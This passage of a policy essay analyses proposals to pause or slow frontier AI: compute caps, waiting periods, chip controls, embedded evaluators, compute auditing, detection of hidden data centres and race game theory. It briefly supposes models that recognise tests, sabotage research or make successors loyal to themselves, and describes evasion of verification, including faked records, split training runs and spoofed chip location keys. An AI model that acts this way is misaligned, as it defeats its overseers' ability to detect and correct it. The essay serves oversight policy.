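Other factors would further reduce the effect of the cut. If the company doubled its total compute to 200 units, the 5% left over would be 10 units instead of 5. More efficient algorithms would let it do more with each unit. Published safety work can also improve capabilities. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later made chatbots commercially useful.

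The cut would affect the largest training runs most. A run that takes three months on 30 units would take 18 months on 5, even if the company did no other research. The company would then probably improve its existing models and put off training a bigger one, so Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning would apply again.

Compute limits also matter for recursive self-improvement. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research non-profit Forethought, argues that once AI can fully automate its own development, progress could keep speeding up even with a fixed amount of compute. It identifies two main obstacles: fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new system may take months. Cutting research compute makes both obstacles bigger, but they still might not be big enough to prevent this acceleration, so a government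 relying on minimum shares would still have to monitor how fast capabilities were rising.

The government could also hold such a rule in reserve. IFP, another Washington think tank, proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous. If a company passed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from that research to serving customers, developing new applications or other agreed uses. This avoids imposing limits before they are needed, but it works only if the government knows when a company has passed the threshold.

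Amodei also wants thresholds. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggested in September that governments could either limit compute for capability research or block models that became more capable without becoming safer. He now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making models safer. That is an advantage, but the rule depends on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A limit on compute works the same way even if a model behaves differently during tests.

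California may be the first place to decide on rules of this kind. On 7 December state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of their compute that the largest developers can use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and trained a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The spending test would exempt most of the smaller developers that Sacks worried about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill, although he says that a year ago he would have worried too much about officials implementing it badly. He adds that another new California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

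### How long a new model should wait

SB 27 would also delay the use of new models in AI research. Amodei made a similar proposal a week earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Under this limit, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests starting with perhaps 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency increase the period substantially (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

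The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait is three to four and a half times as long. How much the extra time matters depends on how quickly models get better at research. If the help that the newest model gives researchers doubles every six months, researchers who have to use a model three months older get about 71% as much help, and those with a model nine months older get about 35%. The table also shows the effect if the help doubles every three months. These figures are illustrative, and they ignore that a wait would itself slow the doubling.

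| Wait before use in research | Help left if it doubles every six months | Help left if it doubles every three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 95% | 90% |
| 60 days | 80% | 63% |
| 90 days | 71% | 50% |
| Nine months | 35% | 13% |

A wait also gives people time to find a model's problems before it shapes the next one. Sixty days would have been long enough for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but only the nine-month rule would have covered the seven months Anthropic took to discover one of its incidents. But as a reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out, capabilities could build up under the nine-month rule while developers got little real-world feedback on the new models' alignment.

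The proposals also differ in what they forbid. Amodei's proposal covers only research that makes future models more capable, so safety researchers could use a new model immediately. That could speed up safety work, but it would also let a misaligned model take part in work meant to detect or correct misalignment. The AI Futures Project's proposal would keep new models out of AI research generally, partly to delay when a model could sabotage research and make its successor loyal to itself. The broader ban is safer if a model is suspect, but Amodei's exemption for safety research seems sensible when nobody has a particular reason to suspect the model.

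Companies could evade both proposals. Under Amodei's, a company could release a series of small upgrades and argue that none was significantly more capable than the last. Under a rule that counts from the end of training, it could declare training finished and call later changes maintenance. SB 27 counts from the last change to the model's weights, which is clearer, but a company that retrained a model to fix a safety fault would have to restart the wait. If a rule covered only a company's own models, two rivals could also use each other's models for research.

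Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the shorter period to pressure from investors and rivals. Häggström is much harsher. He calculates that if Anthropic needed six more generations of Claude to reach the point of no return, the waits would total 84 days, and he thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. By the measure in the table, researchers would lose only 5–10% of the new model's help during a 14-day wait. The wait is useful mainly as a test of whether a company can keep a new model away from certain staff and projects.

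Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh adds that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic has now restricted training, internal use and release at the same time, each for a different length of time. All three restrictions are voluntary, and nobody outside the company can require it to continue them.

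### Limits on the chips themselves

Governments can also restrict the hardware. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly to hold back a rival, but it doesn't ration chips among its own developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes import conditions for all countries. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency, which doesn't currently exist, had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

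Cutting the supply of chips slows AI development only gradually. If a company's compute normally doubles every year, a year without any deliveries would leave it with half the compute it had expected, and all its existing chips would still be running. Supply limits could help to control the industry's pace over several years, but they would not address an immediate concern about a particular model.

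High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, is a narrower target. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The US government has restricted its export to China since December 2024.

Memory matters most when a model is running. To generate each token, the processor normally has to read the model's weights from memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read all of it about 40 times a second, so a model that fills it can generate about 40 tokens a second for any one user, however fast the processor is. A memory shortage would therefore slow reinforcement learning and AI agents, which a cap on training runs may miss. It would also slow service to ordinary customers, because it would affect every use of the hardware, not just research.

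Operators can already shut down a data centre or stop particular programs in it, but governments usually lack the legal power to make them do so. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a company that keeps these files might lose only hours of work in a shutdown and could resume in another building. Officials would therefore have to secure the saved weights as well. They would also need to avoid cutting off unrelated customers who share the site.

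Controls built into chips could make such limits harder to evade, but most are still proposals. One control would stop a chip from working unless it received a new licence every few weeks. Another would prevent a chip from linking up with thousands of others, which would allow small jobs but prevent large training runs. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three US bills on chips. One is the Chip Security Act, which as introduced in 2025 would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Location checks can help catch smugglers, but they don't reveal what a chip is computing.

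A remote off switch would also be an obvious target for hackers and hostile governments, and foreign buyers might refuse chips that Washington could disable. Even if manufacturers added the controls today, chips already in use would not have them. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, chips with the new controls would supply half of it after one year and three-quarters after two. In the meantime, a developer could avoid the controls by training on older chips.

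## Checking that developers comply

A limit on training or internal use only works if someone can tell whether the developer is obeying it. Inspectors have to find out how much compute the developer has, what its chips are doing, which models its staff use, and whether work has moved to another company, another country or a hidden site. With enough access, they can already learn a lot about the machines a developer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats undeclared machines as a separate task, because inspectors have to find them before they can check them.

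### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually seen a model late and briefly. Before Mythos 5.1 came out in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Neither test could reveal much about the models Anthropic was training next.

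Under Amodei's September plan, evaluators embedded in the company would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator that month and gave METR access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can make them remove sensitive information.

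On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

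The public therefore learned of a disagreement about a safety threshold but did not see the evidence needed to judge who was right. A regulator deciding on a pause would need the full version. The law could require evaluators to send the full version to the regulator in confidence and publish only the redacted version.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. American regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation. Even examiners with legal powers can fail. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Federal Reserve supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which would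 help only if someone has the power and will to act on their reports.

### Who pays the evaluator, and what leaks

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to go easy on it. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

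In May METR (2026) criticised its host, Anthropic, for not adequately supporting the conclusion in its February risk report that the danger from automated research was very low. Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole text of the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not do so. Still, an evaluator that could lose its access may soften a report without being asked. It would be better for a regulator to assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all large developers.

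Deeper access also creates a new way for secrets to leak. METR has worked with five of the biggest AI companies, so a thief who broke into its systems might learn something about all of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but called both incidents near misses.

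Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection to auditing that companies rarely make safety claims clear enough for anyone to verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. This is a serious problem for any rule that lets a company continue once it has shown that its model is safe. It matters much less for an order to stop a training run, because an evaluator can check whether the run has stopped without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

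### Auditing the chips

An auditor can check a developer's use of computing power much as they would check its use of money. The developer has a known number of chips, each of which can work a known number of hours, and it has to show what it used those hours for. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 70 million. The missing 2 million chip-hours are less than 3% of the total, but they amount to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the largest training run that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would allow. If a rule limited capability research to 5% of the company's compute, the same gap would let it do over 50% more than the rule allowed. An audit that is accurate enough to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP may be too imprecise to enforce a much lower one.

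The company could also file false records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest re-running a sample of the declared jobs to see whether they give the same results. A re-run can confirm what a program did, but it can't always show whether the program was used for reinforcement learning or for serving customers. The AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposed rules would require auditors to work out which conversations with a model were helping to automate AI research. The auditors would probably need an AI to do most of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

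Power meters offer a rougher check. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites research showing that training and inference draw power in different patterns, and says he can tell them apart using measurements taken further up the grid. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about such methods, because a government determined to cheat could disguise the pattern. Both may be right, because readings from an honest company would be much easier to interpret.

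To check which models staff use, inspectors need to see models that the company hasn't released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which METR had this access to AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. A dishonest company could give testers a less dangerous model than the one its researchers use, so inspectors would also have to compare the weights under test with those running on the company's servers. Some chips could run this comparison in a sealed area without revealing the weights, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

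Evaluators at one company can't see whether a partner firm is running experiments the pause forbids. They would also have to trace contracts, payments and transfers of model weights, and someone with legal powers would have to trace those abroad.

Employees may notice such a transfer first. If a secret project needs 100 people and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With only ten people, it is about 18%. Protection from dismissal and prosecution should make each person more likely to report, but automation will reduce the chance that anyone does, because a lab whose models do most of the research needs fewer people who know what it is doing.

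### Checks that rival states might accept

Rival governments won't readily let each other's inspectors read their code, so researchers have looked for ways to verify claims without exposing the models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early scheme in which software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training that produced them. An inspector could later check that the recorded training produced those weights, then use the record to determine whether the run had broken the rules. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up an unmonitored stock. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting faked training records as an open research problem.

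Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat who defeats one may still fail at the next.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Log what each chip does, for confidential analysis | The chip's maker may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Compare the traffic with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
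| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared jobs add up to all the compute used | Analysts need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | A state may use a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence by spying | Other countries can't easily check it |

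The verification layers that depend on people could offer some assurance fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly think most methods need years of development, but stress that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras.

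Location checks are one of the simpler technical ideas. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes ten milliseconds must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can have another computer answer from an approved location.

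Another method is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. This would slow the exchanges that training needs but still let a model send text to customers. For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which takes about 11 minutes at 25 gigabits per second, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal. Parshall finds that this limit does little to hinder a developer who cheats, except at the smallest sites, because newer training methods exchange updates only occasionally. A much lower limit would work better against ordinary training, though reinforcement learning might still work under it.

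*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans for stopping or restricting AI and finds that all of them need substantial control over compute and most rely on immature technology. It recommends starting to track chips internationally soon, because tracking gets harder as chips spread. IFP also wants the US to speed up work on verification, as Clark reported in *Import AI 468*.

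A complete stop is easier to verify than a slowdown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that if inspectors can't establish what a monitored data centre is doing, they can cut its power and check that it stays off. This needs no new technology, but it cuts off every customer, and much verification research is meant to make such shutdowns unnecessary.

### How large a hidden project could be

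Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site just under that size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months. Most of this year's Claude models reportedly took less compute than that, so a hidden project at such a site might get close to the frontier if it already had the necessary methods and data. It would have little compute to spare for discovering them.

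There are enough untraced chips for such a project. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but 10,000 would be a tiny share of them.

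A government could also try to disguise a larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding 100,000 H100 chips under the sea is technically possible but very demanding, because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Hiding them in a mine would be easier, and hiding them in ordinary industrial buildings would be easier still.

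A developer could also try to evade a pause by splitting a training run across many small sites. Parshall examined sites with only 16 H100s. Each site would use about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as some 20 American homes. About 250 such sites would have to run for two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and more would be needed because training across so many places is inefficient. Most businesses use far less power at night, so a site with its own meter and a constant load would stand out. To avoid this, a careful developer would put the chips behind the meter of a larger business.

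Splitting the project makes each site harder to spot but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If 250 sites were hidden among a million possible buildings, random visits to 12,000 buildings would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. With ten sites, the same chance would require about 260,000 visits. Parshall's more detailed estimates are often around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency already makes. A single site with 20,000 chips would need such a large host facility that only about fifty industrial sites in the country would be suitable, and inspectors could visit them all.

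Searching the grid this way has a good precedent. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that a typical site used about as much power as 16 chips. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power, and a government hiding its own project could falsify the grid data before foreign inspectors saw it. The method is therefore more convincing against a private company than against a state.

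### When the alarm is false

Some buildings where no one is violating the pause also use power around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, Parshall found six with a nearly constant load. At that rate, about 3,700 of the roughly 492,000 such buildings in a national model would come under suspicion, but the model itself contains only about eight with a nearly constant load. Neither source settles the true number, but inspectors should expect to investigate some buildings where they find no violation.

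A mistaken visit to a warehouse does little harm, but a public accusation against a rival state could end an agreement. Inspectors should treat an odd power reading or an anonymous tip as grounds for a visit, and look for physical evidence or matching records before alleging a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the suspect refuses to let inspectors in, other parties could presume a violation, as they can under nuclear non-proliferation rules. This presumption would need an exception for a developer that offers another way to answer the question, such as a neutral inspector, because a compliant company may still have trade secrets to protect.

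## Whether a pause hands the lead to rival companies and countries

A developer that paused would lose ground to any rival that carried on, even if inspectors could confirm that it had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to a question about whether he would support pausing if all his rivals were certain to do the same. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

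### A game with two players

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between pausing for a year and racing. The table shows what each choice is worth to them, in arbitrary units.

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 6 each | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | 3 each |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause, which gives each of them 6, to a race, which gives each of them 3. But A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 8 instead of 6 if B pauses and 3 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race.

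These numbers leave out the danger. Suppose that any race, by one side or both, has a 40% chance of destroying everything for both of them. Racing alone is then worth 4.8 on average, less than the 6 from a joint pause, so A wants to pause if B does. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because racing is worth 1.8 and pausing only 0.6. Both pausing and both racing are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If the danger rises to 70%, that threshold falls to one in seven.

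With these payoffs, racing is always better until the danger reaches 25%. Two sides that disagree about the danger are therefore playing different games. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Someone who believes that has no reason to give up the payoff of 8, however trustworthy the other side is.

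A pause can hold even without the danger if each side can see whether the other has stopped. If payoffs build up evenly over the year and both sides race as soon as one catches the other cheating, a side that cheats earns at a yearly rate of 8 until it is caught and 3 afterwards. If it starts cheating on the first day, it gains only if it stays hidden for more than about seven months.

A fixed end date weakens this protection. If detection takes three months, a side benefits from cheating if it starts in the last five months, because at most two months remain for punishment, too few to outweigh the gain. Each side can foresee this, so each has a reason to start even earlier. A pause that ends when researchers meet a set condition is less exposed to this problem because it has no known final month.

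Pausing alone does much less harm to a developer's competitive position if its lead is large. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for three months and still be nine months ahead, while one that is a month ahead would end up two months behind. But a joint freeze is less attractive to the developer in second place, because it would have to stay second.

### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the size of a lead affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI either succeeds, with a probability equal to the team's safety level, or causes a disaster.

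A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards that team, so at an enmity of 1, losing to that team is as bad as a disaster. When teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. With a lead of 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

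Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. In their model, two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each considers the other's win as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to about 67% if both teams know both, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot stop or respond to each other, so the model explains the pressure to cut corners better than it explains whether a pause would last.

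*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each develop a technology at a fixed speed until they choose to stop, which is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped, after which both still profit from the technology they have built.

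Fudenberg and Koh prove that two racing firms will both stop by the point where the extra profit from continuing while the other has stopped no longer outweighs the extra risk. This result requires that each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and that both know the other is rational. Each then knows that if it stops at that point, the other will see this and stop too.

Their theorem about trust adds two complications. News of a stop arrives after a random delay, and each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The firms have already reached a level of danger at which a rational firm would stop if its rival did. The result depends on *p*, the probability that a rival is rational:

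- When trust is low, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning alone) has both firms racing until disaster.
- At intermediate trust, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (k ÷ odds)², where the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) and k is the odds at which high trust begins.

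In Fudenberg and Koh's example, racing brings disaster after an average of one unit of time, which can be read as a year. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, their formulas class trust as low when *p* is below about 9% and high when it is above about 17%. When *p* is 50%, two rational firms have at most about a 4% chance of never stopping. The 9% and 17% thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this example, and they would be higher if disaster were less likely.

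Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to find out soon is tempted to keep going until it is sure. If *p* is about 8% in the same example, the firms can stop together when the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. Below seven months, it becomes worthwhile for one firm to stop first and let the other follow. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the paper that a slowdown needs both trust and verification. For governments, the paper also implies that slightly better monitoring may not be an improvement.

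Real pauses are usually reversible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this possibility by letting firms slow down, stop and restart. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady speed and that there is danger only while the best model is ahead of it. The table applies the paper's main theorem, which covers strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, to an example. In this example, a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50%, a year of its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 25%, safety advances at half the top speed of capabilities, and the danger is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety.

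| Yearly rate of disaster while ahead of safety | What can be an equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below 12.5% | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 12.5% to 25% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 25% | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

If safety advances at 80% of the top speed instead, the two cutoffs fall to 5% and 10%. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because there is less to gain by outpacing it. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because at middling levels of danger a firm gains by cheating if it can hide a new model for long enough before deploying it.

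In this equilibrium, a firm that is behind races, and the leader may have to wait for it to catch up before both settle into a safe pace. Two American companies might accept that, but American officials would find it much harder to wait for a Chinese company.

### When one company pauses

A company that pauses alone bears most of the loss itself. The country loses little, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Officials who suspect a particular model can therefore stop that company's work while its American rivals maintain the national lead. This is a good reason to treat suspicion of one model differently from worry about the whole industry, but it doesn't apply if every leading company has the same fault or if the company that takes over is more careless.

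David Sacks thinks companies should act by themselves. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), published the day after Amodei's September essay, quotes Sacks's reply that the easiest way for the companies to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also told them to stop seeking a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He opposed an approval process too, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

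Sacks is right that a company that thinks its model is dangerous needs nobody's permission to stop. But liability mostly applies after harm has occurred, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. His advice is also harder to follow if companies take "agree" literally. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to develop more slowly could look like an agreement to limit output.

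The companies soon faced that accusation in court. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in September, relying on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that the suit alleges harm to paying subscribers. Public support for the same idea doesn't prove that the companies made an agreement, but the suit gives their lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing one.

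AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported the administration's dismissive response. Officials could reasonably refuse a broad exemption, since the companies might use it to fix prices or shut out newcomers. A narrower exemption could cover only named safety measures and let a regulator attend the talks. A lawful government order to every frontier developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

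### When one country pauses

On 13 September, Trump gave the main argument against a national pause, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails might be needed, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen". Superville and Tang also reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted safety measures that would let the country keep its lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow development, but neither he nor Johnson gave details.

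The size of the American lead is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lead in computing power was larger. In a 2025 dataset covering only part of the world's AI supercomputers, Epoch AI researchers found that about 75% of the computing performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. Both estimates are old for this field, and Axios reported in the summer that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap.

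If the United States leads China by seven months and China continues at full speed, a six-month American pause would reduce the lead to one month, and a one-year pause would put China five months ahead. Advocates of a pause reply that China would slow down, because its developers learn from American models. They can do this by distillation, which requires only a model's answers, or by stealing its weights or the methods used to build it. If half of China's progress came from these sources and that half stopped, a six-month pause would shorten the American lead by three months instead of six.

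That reply is weaker for a short pause than for a long one, because existing American models could still be copied after training stopped. A Chinese lab seven months behind would still have better models to copy for most or all of a six-month pause. The lack of new American models would slow it mainly once it had nearly caught up and had to find the next improvements itself. Nobody has published a reliable measure of how much Chinese progress depends on copying. American companies have an interest in exaggerating that dependence, and Chinese labs also develop methods of their own.

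How much of the lead a pause gives up depends on what it stops. Stopping the release of new models prevents foreign labs from training on those models' answers, while American companies can keep improving the models internally. This protects the lead best, but it does nothing about a model that is dangerous inside the company. Stopping training while existing models stay on sale halts American progress and still lets foreign labs distil those models. A government that had to stop training could protect some of the lead by restricting access to the strongest existing models and using the time to secure their weights.

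A smaller lead also matters only if it changes who builds the most dangerous systems, and how safely. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if an American company builds them first and 30% if a Chinese company does, and that China now has a 10% chance of being first. The overall risk is then 21%. If a pause cuts the risk from an American company being first to 15%, it lowers the overall risk as long as China's chance of being first stays below 40%.

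These numbers are invented, and the calculation counts only disasters. Many Americans, including Amodei, would consider Chinese dominance terrible even if the AI worked perfectly. In a September essay quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". In the 2013 model, this is high enmity, which makes a leader skimp on safety. Trump argues as if being first meant winning, but being first with a model that its own developers can't control would not give the United States the advantage he wants.

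Huang rejects the need to choose between safety and speed. 정 (2026) reports in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* that Huang told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September that safety is an engineering problem, that good testing can manage the risks, and that companies can hold back products they have not shown to be safe. He saw no need for new laws. Better testing would help, but holding back a product is a decision about release, and OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

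Hong (2026) reported in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* that Huang also questioned the motives of AI leaders calling for a slowdown. Huang has a commercial interest too, because his company sells the chips that a pause on training might leave idle. Dina noted that only weeks earlier Huang had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. That position is close to the case for stopping a particular suspect model.

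A country can also try to lengthen its lead before using it to slow down. Clark reported that IFP wants to extend the American lead to give the government more time to manage automated AI research, and also wants to keep international cooperation possible. Chip controls could help extend the lead but make cooperation harder, since Chinese leaders have little reason to discuss a joint slowdown with a government that appears to want only China to slow down.

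### When the main countries pause together

Beijing described the September calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The response is easier to understand given that Amodei's essay asked for Chinese cooperation while also describing a Chinese lead as a danger to the world. Guo's quoted words do not rule out a joint slowdown on equal terms.

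Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gives a fuller Chinese critique of Anthropic's June proposal. It argues that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would fall outside any agreement, and that several generations of models would appear while diplomats negotiated. It also points out that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares three days before publishing the proposal, and that five days after publication it released Fable 5.

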